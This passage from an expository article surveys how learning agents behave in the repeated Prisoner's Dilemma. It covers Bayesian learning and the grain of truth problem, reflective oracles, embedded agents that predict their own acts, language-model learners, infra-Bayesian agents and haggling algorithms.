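The learner therefore defects first, which is the right choice given its prior. But if the other player uses grim trigger, this one defection permanently ends cooperation and lowers the learner's payoff by 4.44. The learner then identifies the other player's policy too late to benefit from knowing it.

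A learner that keeps cooperating can't tell whether a cooperative opponent uses tit-for-tat or grim trigger, because the two policies make the same moves until somebody defects. Defecting once would reveal which it is, but would lower the learner's payoff by 0.6 against tit-for-tat and 4.44 against grim trigger. Steady cooperation is the best reply to both, so the information would be useless, and a learner that calculates correctly doesn't defect to get it. A learner that experiments at random will eventually defect, and an opponent using grim trigger will then never cooperate again.

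A learner that calculates correctly can also defect against a cooperator. Suppose the learner thinks the other player either cooperates unconditionally or uses grim trigger. Permanent defection earns 15 against the first policy and 7 against the second, while cooperation earns 10 against both. The learner defects if it assigns unconditional cooperation a probability above 3/8.

### Learning to predict, and then what

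In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) gave a condition under which Bayesian learners end up in equilibrium, if each knows its own payoffs and plays a best reply to its beliefs. Each player's prior must give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition known as a *grain of truth*. The players' forecasts of the rest of the game then become accurate, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, or an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy.

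The prior probability w that the learner gives to the other player's true policy can be very small. The learner's probability for any sequence of moves is at least w times the true probability, which limits how wrong its forecasts can be. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites the result that the total error over the whole game has an upper bound proportional to log(1/w). Lowering w from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles this bound.

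The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose δ is 0.8 and both players consider only "always defect" and grim trigger. As in the earlier example of an uncertain player facing grim trigger, each cooperates in the first round if it assigns grim trigger a probability of at least 1/4. The table shows the first player's total, followed by the second player's.

| | Second player gives grim trigger 0.3 | Second player gives grim trigger 0.2 |
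|---|---|---|
| **First player gives grim trigger 0.3** | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| **First player gives grim trigger 0.2** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

A player with a prior of 0.3 in effect uses grim trigger, and one with a prior of 0.2 always defects. Each therefore uses a policy that the other considered possible, so the grain-of-truth condition holds in all four cases and play settles into an equilibrium. But the players cooperate in only one case. The folk theorem allows many equilibria, and here the priors determine which one the players reach.

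A player can also forecast actual play accurately and still be wrong about how the other player would respond to moves that are never made. For example, if two players always defect, each may be wrong about how the other would have responded to cooperation in the first round, and neither will observe anything that corrects the mistake.

### Priors that leave out the truth

The grain of truth can be missing even in simple cases. Suppose the learner that starts by defecting meets another learner with the same three hypotheses but a more hopeful prior, which leads it to start by cooperating. After the first round, the hopeful learner is certain that it faces a permanent defector, so it starts defecting. The first learner, having seen cooperation, tries to restore it by cooperating in the second round. This rules out the hopeful learner's last hypothesis, since a permanent defector would not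 have cooperated, and the other two policies were already ruled out because they would not have started with defection. What the hopeful learner has observed now has probability zero under all three hypotheses, so Bayes' rule would require it to divide by zero.

The first learner's best reply to its three hypotheses was not one of the three. Adding its policy to the hopeful learner's list may not help because, as Meulemans and colleagues explain, a player with a longer list may have a different best reply, which may then be missing from the other player's list, and so on. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of policies that contains the best replies of players who are uncertain which policy in the class they face.

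*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996) showed that in many games it is hard for players to reply optimally to their beliefs without doing something the other player had ruled out. One example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Suppose each player thinks the other either always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses the coin every time. A player's best reply is to learn which of these it faces and take advantage of it. But none of the three policies responds to earlier rounds, so any player who replies optimally does something the other had ruled out.

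The more general theorem in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003) shows that three requirements cannot all be met. Players must be able to learn to predict any policies on their lists of what the other might use, each must have a best reply that is on the other's list, and the lists must be reasonably diverse. Diversity means, roughly, that a list containing a policy also contains simple variants of it, such as the same policy with heads and tails exchanged. In the proof, every policy has an "evil twin", a policy for the other player that makes the first one a bad choice for anyone who has learned to predict the twin. A diverse list contains these twins, so a player who can learn to predict every policy on its list has no best reply on the other's list.

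The theorem does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma. One part applies to impatient players, but only in games where neither has a dominant act, and in the dilemma defection is dominant. The other part applies to players with any discount factor, but only if the most a player can guarantee itself with a fixed act is less than its minimax payoff, and in the dilemma both are 1. An impatient player can always defect, whatever it believes, so the other player only needs to include that policy in its list. Patient players may want to use more complicated policies, and their priors can still leave out the other player's actual policy, as in the example with the hopeful learner.

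Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that play will converge to equilibrium if the players can learn optimal play, even if they can't learn every policy on a list. Players can meet this weaker requirement in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

Another obstacle arises when players don't know each other's payoffs. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) considers matching pennies played for prizes such as ice cream and milk shakes, where neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. A player is willing to randomize only if it expects exactly the same payoff from heads and tails. The values of the prizes come from a continuous range, but only finitely many forecasts are possible after a given number of rounds, so the chance of an exact tie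 is zero. So neither player ever randomizes. Whatever they choose, one of them would have chosen differently if it had predicted the other correctly, so at least one player's forecast is badly wrong in every round.

This simple argument applies to players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to players with any discount factor below 1, and to any learning rule based on observed moves. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other's moves, and play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem covers games like matching pennies, in which every equilibrium requires randomizing among all the acts. Slight uncertainty about payoffs does not have this effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection remains dominant in each round and permanent defection remains an equilibrium. If the payoffs can vary without limit, however, a Prisoner's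 Dilemma has some chance of becoming a game like matching pennies, in which case the theorem applies.

### Reflective oracles

The grain of truth problem also affects the most general Bayesian learners. AIXI, an idealized agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has a prior that covers every computable environment. But AIXI is not computable, so its prior excludes any environment that contains a second AIXI.

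*Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes a hypothetical device that lets programs reason about each other without this regress. A program can query the oracle about whether some program outputs 1 with probability above p, even if that program uses the same oracle. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return a random answer.

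Random answers prevent a version of the liar's paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle may answer at random.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses these oracles to construct a suitable class of environments, containing every environment that a program with access to such an oracle can produce. A Bayesian agent whose prior covers this class can compute its best policy with the same oracle, so the class also includes environments containing other such agents. Each agent then has a grain of truth about the others. No ordinary program can answer every question the oracle can, but *Limit-Computable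 Grains of Truth* (2025) shows that ordinary computation can approximate the solution as closely as one likes.

Even with a grain of truth, a Bayesian agent that also has to learn what kind of environment it is in can still do badly, because it may never try the act that would have shown it a better policy. The convergence result in the 2016 paper is therefore for agents that use *Thompson sampling*. Such an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again.

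CDT agents that share a reflective oracle have correct beliefs about each other, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium. They therefore both defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, even if they are exact copies.

The repeated game has many equilibria, and there are many reflective oracles. The choice of oracle determines which equilibrium the agents play, so a shared oracle solves their coordination problem before the game starts. *Attacking the grain of truth problem*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, objects that all the results for several agents assume a shared oracle. Real agents would need limited substitutes for the oracle, and there are probably many of those too. If one agent's substitute implies that both players use grim trigger and the other's implies that both always defect, the first agent cooperates, the second defects, and both forecasts are wrong.

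### A new partner every round

All these learners meet the same opponent repeatedly. If each round instead draws players at random from very large populations, a player who defects will almost certainly never meet that partner again, and its defection will have a negligible effect on how its later partners behave. Retaliation then gives it no reason to cooperate. The argument requires large populations because in a small group, the effects of a defection could reach the defector through a chain of partners.

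In a *mortal population game*, each player survives a round with probability γ, and a newcomer with no memories replaces each player who dies. In the long run, a share (1 − γ)γᵗ of the population has played exactly t rounds. With γ = 0.99, players have played 99 rounds on average, which gives most of them time to learn.

Suppose the population has reached a steady state, in which the mix of players' histories stays the same from round to round. Each player then faces moves that are in effect independent draws from a fixed distribution, which it can learn by counting how often its partners have made each move. As γ approaches 1, nearly everyone has had time to learn and plays a best reply, so the population's average behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is for everyone to defect. A steady state exists if the players' policies are continuous,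 but continuity does not guarantee that a population starting elsewhere will reach it.

CDT agents would defect here without learning anything. EDT agents may cooperate if they regard their own choice as evidence about what similar players in the population choose. A learner that only counts other players' past moves ignores this evidence.

### Agents that predict their own acts

Meulemans and colleagues study learners whose hypotheses do include the learner itself. An ordinary Bayesian learner has beliefs about its environment and chooses its own policy separately. Their *embedded* Bayesian agent has hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which describes both how the agent acts and how everything around it responds, including the other players. The agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations. One reason for this design is that the other players are trying to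 predict the agent, so an accurate account of them has to include the agent itself.

The agent also learns from its own acts. Let w(λ) be the probability of universe λ, and let λ(a) be the probability that the agent does a in that universe. After the agent does a, the new probability is

w(λ | a) = w(λ) · λ(a) / ρ(a),

where ρ(a) is the average of λ(a) over all universes, weighted by their probabilities. It then updates on what it observes in the usual way.

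Suppose an agent considers four possible universes. In the first, which has probability 0.4, both players use grim trigger. In the second, which also has probability 0.4, both always defect. In the other two, which have probability 0.1 each, one player uses grim trigger and the other always defects. Before considering its own act, the agent thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Given that the agent cooperates, only two universes remain possible, and the probability that the other player cooperates is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Given that the agent defects, that probability is 0.2. In a single round, cooperating has an expected value of 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so the agent cooperates.

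An agent that predicts its own acts need not reason evidentially. A CDT agent could hold the same beliefs about universes and evaluate each act without updating on it. It would give the other player's cooperation a probability of 0.5 whichever act it considered, so it would defect. Meulemans and colleagues discuss this option but choose the evidential rule, partly because it allows more cooperation and partly because it suits AI models that predict acts and observations in a single sequence. They leave out FDT because they consider it too hard to formalize in their setting.

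The agent's beliefs about itself must also be linked to its beliefs about others. An earlier design called Self-AIXI also predicts its own behaviour, but it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so its actions give it no evidence about what another player will do.

### Links that survive learning

In the earlier two-round example, an EDT agent defected after just one round of mutual cooperation because it had already learned that both players were cooperative. The agent with four universes has a more basic problem after such a round, because it cannot calculate what to expect if it defects. Only the universe with two grim-trigger players remains, and the agent never defects first in that universe, so it would be conditioning on an event with probability zero.

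Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning the agent must give every possible history and act a nonzero probability. The agent can meet this requirement by including, among the universes it considers possible, one in which everything happens at random. But the agent's choice then depends on what it thinks would accompany an unlikely defection.

Suppose that, after a long record of cooperation, the agent expects both players to cooperate in the next round with probability 0.988 and both to defect with probability 0.008. Each of the two outcomes in which only one player defects has probability 0.002. Defections are rare but usually shared, perhaps because both players run the same program and it sometimes switches to defection. The other player cooperates with probability 0.998 if the agent cooperates and 0.2 if it defects. In this round alone, cooperating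 is worth about 2 and defecting 1.4, so the agent keeps cooperating. If the two players' rare defections were independent, the agent's defection would be no evidence about what the other player does, and defecting would be worth almost 3.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent which prefers simple hypotheses will expect some links of this kind. Suppose one player's program takes 1,000 bits to write down. Two unrelated programs of this length take 2,000 bits, but two copies take only slightly more than 1,000, because the program can be written once with an instruction to run it twice. A *Solomonoff prior* roughly halves a universe's probability for each additional bit in its description, so it strongly favours universes with similar players. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. This result is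 weaker than what cooperation in a single round requires, which is a dependence Δ of at least 1/2.

### Embedded equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents, drawing partly on Spohn's dependency equilibria. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including beliefs about itself and how its behaviour relates to that of others. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the policies are optimal given how similar the agents actually are. Embedded equilibrium is their counterpart to Nash equilibrium, but it allows two copies of an agent to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

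Their convergence theorem resembles Kalai and Lehrer's. If each embedded agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the universe they share, the agents come to play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. They converge towards an embedded equilibrium only under additional conditions.

The difference matters because agents see only what accompanies the acts they take. Two agents may always cooperate because each believes that the other would defect whenever it defected itself. If this belief is false, they will never observe evidence against it. Two copies may also defect forever because each believes that its own cooperation would be an accident that the other wouldn't match. Both cases fit the description of a subjective embedded equilibrium. So whether the agents cooperate may again depend on their priors, which now include beliefs about how similar they are.

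In a repeated game, an embedded agent can have two reasons to cooperate, retaliation and similarity. Suppose that two players have cooperated so far, and the agent is sure that the other will continue if it does. If the agent defects, the other cooperates in the same round with probability d, and both defect in all later rounds. Cooperating forever is worth 2/(1 − δ), and defecting now is worth 1 + 2d + δ/(1 − δ). Since Δ is 1 − d here, the agent cooperates when

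Δ ≥ (1 − 2δ) / (2(1 − δ)).

At δ = 0 this is the one-shot threshold of 1/2. At δ = 0.2 the agent needs a Δ of 0.375, and at δ = 0.4 it needs about 0.17. Once δ reaches 1/2, retaliation is enough without any similarity. Two players can therefore sustain cooperation even if they meet too rarely for retaliation to work on its own and are not similar enough to cooperate in a single round.

The theorem still requires a grain of truth, which is harder to guarantee when the hypotheses include the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can provide it. They also prove that an alternative exists, the *reflective universal inductor*, an idealized predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. The objection to reflective oracles seems to apply to this inductor too, since the agents must again share a device that determines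 what each expects of the others.

### Language models as learners

Kang (2026) applies the theory to language models in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. Many theorems about Bayesian learning assume that players always choose a best reply to their beliefs. Kang cites experiments in which language models instead behave more like noisy samplers. In his model, which is close to Thompson sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis about the other player at random, according to its current probabilities, and plays a best reply to that hypothesis.

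With the three hypotheses from the start of this section, such an agent would draw "always defect" 70 per cent of the time and defect in the first round. The other 30 per cent of the time, it would draw one of the other two policies and cooperate. If two such agents met, both would cooperate in the first round 9 per cent of the time.

Kang proves that agents of this kind eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in infinitely repeated games, without special training. The result also holds for agents that don't know their own payoffs in advance and see only noisy rewards. Such an agent draws a hypothesis about its payoffs as well as one about the other player.

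The proof assumes a grain of truth, so it does not solve the problem that reflective oracles address. It also excludes a class of games, identified by Norman, in which learning and optimal play still conflict. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not in this class, because a player who defects against an opponent's best reply gets its minimax payoff of 1. The theorem therefore applies to the dilemma, but its conclusion is consistent with both permanent defection and cooperation.

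Kang proves a weaker result for agents that predict only the other player's next move and choose the best reply to it. These agents converge to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

Kang tested these predictions with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, in five repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about marketing promotions. The model played against itself in three versions. The first used the model as it was, the second predicted the other player's next move and replied to it, and the third inferred the other player's whole policy and planned ahead. The theory predicts that the second version will often reach a one-shot equilibrium and that only planning ahead will reliably sustain equilibria that depend on later rounds. Kang reports that the results confirmed the theory.

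In these experiments, both players were the same model using the same procedure. This makes it more likely that each can predict the other, so the results are weak evidence for Kang's broader claim about agents that different companies developed independently.

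## How infra-Bayesian agents learn in the repeated game

A Bayesian learner's prior must include the policy that the other player uses, which is hard to arrange when the other player is an equally complicated learner. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory Vanessa Kosoy and other researchers have developed since 2020, relaxes this requirement. An infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses can describe only part of the other player's behaviour. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the rest and plans for the worst case.

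One possible hypothesis is that the other player cooperates whenever the agent cooperated in the previous round. This doesn't specify what the other player does in the first round or after the agent defects, so it is true of tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation, and countless policies that respond to defection in strange ways. The agent doesn't need to find out which of these it faces. If it always cooperates, it gets 2 in every round after the first. Defecting once would bring it 3, but the other player might then defect in the next round. Steady cooperation has the best worst case, so a patient agent can count on about 2 a round if the hypothesis is true.

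### Keeping the value of ruled-out branches

In a finite problem, the agent stores its beliefs as a set Ψ of *affine measures*. Each one consists of a probability distribution μ over possible histories, a scale λ and an offset b. If f is the payoff in each history, the measure assigns it the value

λ · E[f] + b,

where E[f] is the expected payoff under μ. The agent values a policy by the lowest of these numbers in Ψ and chooses the policy for which this lowest number is highest. At the start, every λ is 1 and every b is 0, so the rule is ordinary maximin. If Ψ has only one member, it is ordinary expected utility.

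The scale and offset matter once the agent observes something. Like a Bayesian learner, it deletes the histories that the observation has ruled out, but it first adds their contribution to the offset. If L is the event that it observed, then

- the new distribution keeps only the histories in L, at their old weights;
- the new offset is b + λ · E[payoff in histories outside L].

With this update, the player in the earlier example no longer switches from M to N after learning that the opponent had not gone out. The table shows the three extreme distributions in that player's set and the values an infra-Bayesian player gives each act after the same news.

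| Distribution before the news | Offset after the news | Value of M | Value of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for certain | 0 | 101 | 100 |
| Right 0.98, left 0.02 | 0 | 98.98 | 100.02 |
| Right 0.98, out 0.02 | −0.02 | 98.96 | 97.98 |

The worst case is 98.96 for M and 97.98 for N, exactly as before the news, so the player sticks to M. An ordinary maximin player switches because Bayes' rule turns the last row into certainty that the opponent goes right, which removes N's worst case. (The infra-Bayesian agent finally rescales all its measures in the same way, so that a constant payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1. This doesn't affect the ranking.)

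Epstein and Le Breton proved that no update keeps a maximin agent consistent in every problem, but their proof covers only updates that produce another set of ordinary distributions. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids the inconsistency by remembering more than such a set. As a result, a danger that it knows has passed can still affect what it does now. This will seem odd to an agent that judges each choice only by what can still happen, but not to an FDT agent, which also settles on a whole policy in advance.

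### Cooperating with a copy

An infra-Bayesian agent defects in a single round if its set of distributions is the same whichever act it considers, because defection is then better under every distribution in the set. But the theory also allows the set to depend on the agent's own policy π, written Ψ(π). If the agent faces an exact copy of itself, Ψ(cooperate) contains only the case in which the copy cooperates, and Ψ(defect) contains only the case in which the copy defects. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1, so the agent cooperates.

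*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* derives this dependence from a single hypothesis about a perfect predictor. The agent is completely uncertain about what the predictor expects. Under the hypothesis, acting against the prediction is a logical contradiction and counts as the best possible outcome. An imagined adversary trying to hurt the agent therefore never chooses a false prediction. The same construction works for a copy of the agent.

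| | Adversary has the copy cooperate | Adversary has the copy defect | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | Contradiction | 2 |
| **Agent defects** | Contradiction | 1 | 1 |

If the other player is a copy with probability s and might do anything otherwise, the agent cooperates when s is at least 1/2, like the cautious FDT agent described earlier.

Infra-Bayesianism agrees with EDT with zero probability for false predictions in Newcomb's problem, but the two differ elsewhere, according to a reply to a reader of the post *Infra-Bayesianism distillation*. They differ, for example, when a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 on heads. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An EDT agent that has seen heads keeps its $100, as a CDT agent does. An infra-Bayesian agent compares whole policies, finds that paying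 is worth $4,950 on average, and pays. FDT also recommends paying, and *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes infra-Bayesian choice as an approximation to FDT that can run as code.

The approximation fails when the agent never has a chance to contradict a false prediction. Suppose the players move in turn, and the first player cooperates only if it predicts that the second will answer cooperation with cooperation. An FDT agent in the second position cooperates in return and gets 2. For an infra-Bayesian agent, the worst case is that the first player wrongly expects to be exploited and defects. The agent would defect in reply whether or not the prediction was true, so nothing in the history contradicts it. The cooperative policy is therefore worth only 1, the same as always defecting, and the agent has no reason to adopt it.

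A little noise solves this in a long game. If the first player sometimes cooperates by accident, the agent will eventually return cooperation and contradict the false prediction. If accidents happen in 1 per cent of rounds, the chance that this takes more than 500 rounds is below 1 per cent. The post proves that, for a patient agent, the infra-Bayesian optimum is also the true optimum whenever a condition called *pseudocausality* holds. Roughly, a bad policy must differ from every optimal one in at least one situation that arises under the bad policy.

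### The first implementation

Nearly all of this was theory until May 2026, when Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues presented the first working agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent handles only problems in which one round has no effect on the next, so it can't represent retaliation, and their experiments include no repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

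They first checked that the infra-Bayesian agent behaves like a Bayesian one when it has no Knightian uncertainty. Each agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. In all four versions of this problem, the infra-Bayesian agent made exactly the same choices and had exactly the same losses as a Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses.

In the experiment's version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box holds 1, and the other holds 10 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the visible one. With a predictor of accuracy α, taking only the other box has an expected payoff of 10α, and taking both has an expected payoff of 11 − 10α. Taking one box is therefore better when α is above 0.55, and the agent switched to it at that point. Lewis's threshold of (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the two amounts (here 1/10), is also 0.55. An EDT agent would switch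 at the same point. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tests its decision rule and not its learning.

In a further experiment, the agent knew only ranges for the two arms' chances of paying out, 0.3 to 0.7 for the first and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The actual chances could change every round. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees at least 0.4 on average. It would choose that arm even after the first had paid more for a long time, because an adversary could be luring it. Aryal and colleagues report that the agent had a better worst case than Bayesian agents, but they gave the Bayesian agents priors concentrated on a single corner of the allowed range. They note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

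The *trap bandit* shows the benefits and drawbacks of caution more clearly. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was which but none for whether the world was risky, while the Bayesian agents had a prior over both. Regret is the expected payoff an agent loses by not knowing everything about its world.

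| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds, in which always choosing the worse arm gives a regret of 40. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, so it gave up nearly everything it could have gained by taking the risk. In a repeated dilemma, the same caution could stop an agent from ever finding out whether its partner would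 cooperate.

### Haggling

A post on learning in repeated games, *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, proposes an algorithm that experiments much more boldly. The idea is Kosoy's, and a scholar she supervised wrote it up. Each agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the other player and a prior over them. The agents need not share a list or a prior. Each then follows these steps:

1. Find the hypotheses that are consistent with everything so far.
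2. Of these, keep the ones with the highest value, meaning the best payoff that the agent could guarantee itself if the hypothesis were true.
3. Pick one of them at random, according to the prior.
4. Work out the best policy under that hypothesis.
5. Follow this policy until an observation refutes the hypothesis, then return to the first step.

The agent is cautious about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. It starts with high demands and lowers them only when the other player's moves force it to.

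Each hypothesis is a small finite-state machine. For each state and each move by the agent, it lists the moves the other player might make. The lists contain no probabilities, so a single move that isn't on the list refutes the hypothesis. Tit-for-tat fits this format, but a player who defects at random in 1 per cent of rounds doesn't. The agent's hypotheses always include one that allows anything to happen, which no observation can refute. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this hypothesis has a value of 1, because an agent that always defects gets at least that.

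Suppose two very patient agents both have the following list. If an agent breaks one of the conditions, the other player may do anything until the agent starts again.

| Hypothesis about the other player | Agent's best policy | Value per round |
|---|---|---|
| It always cooperates | Always defect | 3 |
| It cooperates from round 2 on, provided that the agent cooperates in rounds 3, 5, 7 and so on | Alternate | 2.5 |
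| Once the agent has cooperated, it cooperates for as long as the agent does | Always cooperate | 2 |
| It may do anything | Always defect | 1 |

Both agents defect in round 1, which refutes each one's first hypothesis. Both defect again in round 2, which refutes the second. They cooperate in round 3 and every round after it, and each sees the other do what it expects.

This result depends on timing, and giving one agent an extra, more ambitious hypothesis can turn permanent cooperation into permanent defection. Suppose the second agent has an extra hypothesis worth 2.5, under which the first agent cooperates from round 3 on if the second cooperates in rounds 4, 6, 8 and so on. The second agent now defects in round 3, when the first begins to cooperate. Both cooperate in round 4, but the second defects again in round 5. This refutes the first agent's hypothesis worth 2, so the first agent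 defects from round 6 on. Its defection in round 6 refutes the second agent's extra hypothesis. The second agent then tries steady cooperation in round 7, but the first defects again, and the second also defects from then on.

Agents with longer lists of hypotheses have more chances to hold matching ones at the same time. The post relies on *password hypotheses*, under which the other player may do anything until the agent has made a particular sequence of moves, the password. After that, the other player plays its part in a fixed cycle for as long as the agent does. The third hypothesis in the table is an example, with "cooperate" as the password. If two agents finish their passwords in the same round and expect matching cycles, neither will see anything that refutes its hypothesis. Otherwise, each moves on to another password. Because the passwords have different lengths, the agents' timing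 keeps shifting, and with enough passwords they should eventually finish in the same round.

The algorithm also requires every hypothesis to be *resettable*, meaning that the agent can always get back to the starting state. Otherwise, testing one hypothesis might ruin the agent's chances under another. Grim trigger is not resettable. A haggling agent opens with defection if it has the ambitious hypothesis that the other player always cooperates, and against a grim-trigger player it can then never get more than 1 a round. This can happen even if grim trigger is not among the agent's hypotheses, because the agent may still meet a player who uses it.

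### What the algorithm guarantees

Proposition 1 is the main result the post proves about the algorithm. If some hypothesis h on the agent's list is true of the other player, and the prior gives h positive weight, then the agent's average payoff is at least the value of h in the limit as δ approaches 1. This holds even if the agent never identifies h or acts on it.

No observation can refute a true hypothesis, so h always remains available and the agent only acts on hypotheses whose value is at least as high. Some of these are false, but until one is refuted, the other player's behavior is consistent with it. The proof divides the rounds played under each hypothesis into cycles, which begin and end in the same state of that hypothesis, and leftover rounds. Within a cycle, the agent must earn about as much as the hypothesis's value. Otherwise, an adversary could repeat the cycle forever without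 refuting the hypothesis and hold the agent below the value it had supposedly guaranteed itself. The remaining losses come from the leftover rounds and from resetting, and both are limited because the list and the machines are finite.

Suppose the list has K hypotheses with at most N states each, and R is the largest difference between two payoffs. The agent's average payoff is then at least

value of h − 3(1 − δ)KN²R.

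With 100 hypotheses, five states and R = 3, the subtracted term is 22,500 × (1 − δ). It falls below 0.1 only if the game lasts more than 225,000 rounds on average. The bound is loose, but the guarantee requires far more patience than cooperating with a known grim-trigger player, where the threshold is δ = 1/2.

If tit-for-tat is on the agent's list of hypotheses, a very patient agent is guaranteed about 2 a round against a tit-for-tat player. Against an unconditional cooperator, it can be guaranteed about 3. But against another haggling agent, the only hypothesis certain to be true is that anything can happen, so the proposition guarantees only 1, which the agent could get by always defecting. The post doesn't prove any of its claims about cooperation between two such agents.

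### From high demands to a settlement

According to the post, two haggling agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma will probably both begin by trying to exploit each other. They refute each other's most ambitious hypotheses and lower their demands until they reach a pair of average payoffs that the game can produce. The next stage depends on how similar their lists and priors are.

- If the agents are similar enough, their demands fall together. They reach hypotheses that have them cooperating most of the time, and a pair of matching passwords can then lock them into mutual cooperation, for about 2 each.
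- If one agent has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses, it gives way sooner. The two may then cooperate in most rounds while the more demanding agent defects in the rest. If it defects in one round out of five, the averages are 1.6 and 2.2.
- If one agent has far fewer, its demand may drop to 1 before the other has come down. It could settle for exploitation in half the rounds, with averages of 1 and 2.5. Mutual defection is more likely, because the hypothesis that anything can happen is simple and impossible to refute.

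A stubborn prior can therefore win a better share, but it can also leave both agents with 1.

The post states two conjectures. The first, which doesn't apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, is that in games with a single Pareto-efficient outcome, agents with enough password hypotheses of sufficiently varied length will find that outcome with probability approaching 1 as the allowed machines grow. The second is that in any two-player game, play will settle either close to a Pareto-efficient outcome or in a state where one agent gets only its minimax payoff and the other plays a best reply. Mutual defection is such a state in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the second conjecture, even if true, doesn't imply that the agents will cooperate.

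The informal argument also has gaps. The agents may accidentally refute the passwords they need before their demands become compatible. They also have to start their cycles in step, since two agents that each expect to exploit the other in even-numbered rounds will clash. The post suggests hypotheses that tolerate small deviations but doesn't show that these are enough. Finally, the agents settle down only because their lists of hypotheses are finite. An agent that kept adding hypotheses would sometimes stop cooperating to test a more ambitious one, and might refute the hypothesis that the other player's cooperation depends on.

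Kosoy later reviewed *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, noting that she was hardly impartial. She calls the states where such agents settle *haggling equilibria* and considers them a possible advance on the folk theorem, which allows both efficient and inefficient outcomes. A typical haggling equilibrium between two players is Pareto-efficient, though some are not. But she calls the argument that agents would reach one "pretty informal" and says it is not yet even a rigorous conjecture. She sees two ways to complete it. Researchers could make convergence to these equilibria a goal and look for efficient algorithms that achieve it. Or they could show that any agent with good enough guarantees of its own will converge to them, which would be a much stronger reason to expect cooperation.

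### Earlier work on aspirations

Haggling resembles an older idea in which players have an *aspiration level*, a payoff they regard as good enough. *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994) models a player who becomes more likely to repeat an act if its payoff was above the player's aspiration level, and less likely if it was below. The aspiration level has to match the player's long-run average payoff.

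In the simplest version, aspirations are fixed, and players repeat an action if its payoff satisfies them and switch if it doesn't. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) finds that two such players reach mutual cooperation only if both aspirations lie between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If both aspirations are 1.5, for example, two defectors each get 1, so both switch to cooperation and stay there. If only one player defects, the cooperator gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch to cooperation. The players therefore reach mutual cooperation within two rounds from any starting point.

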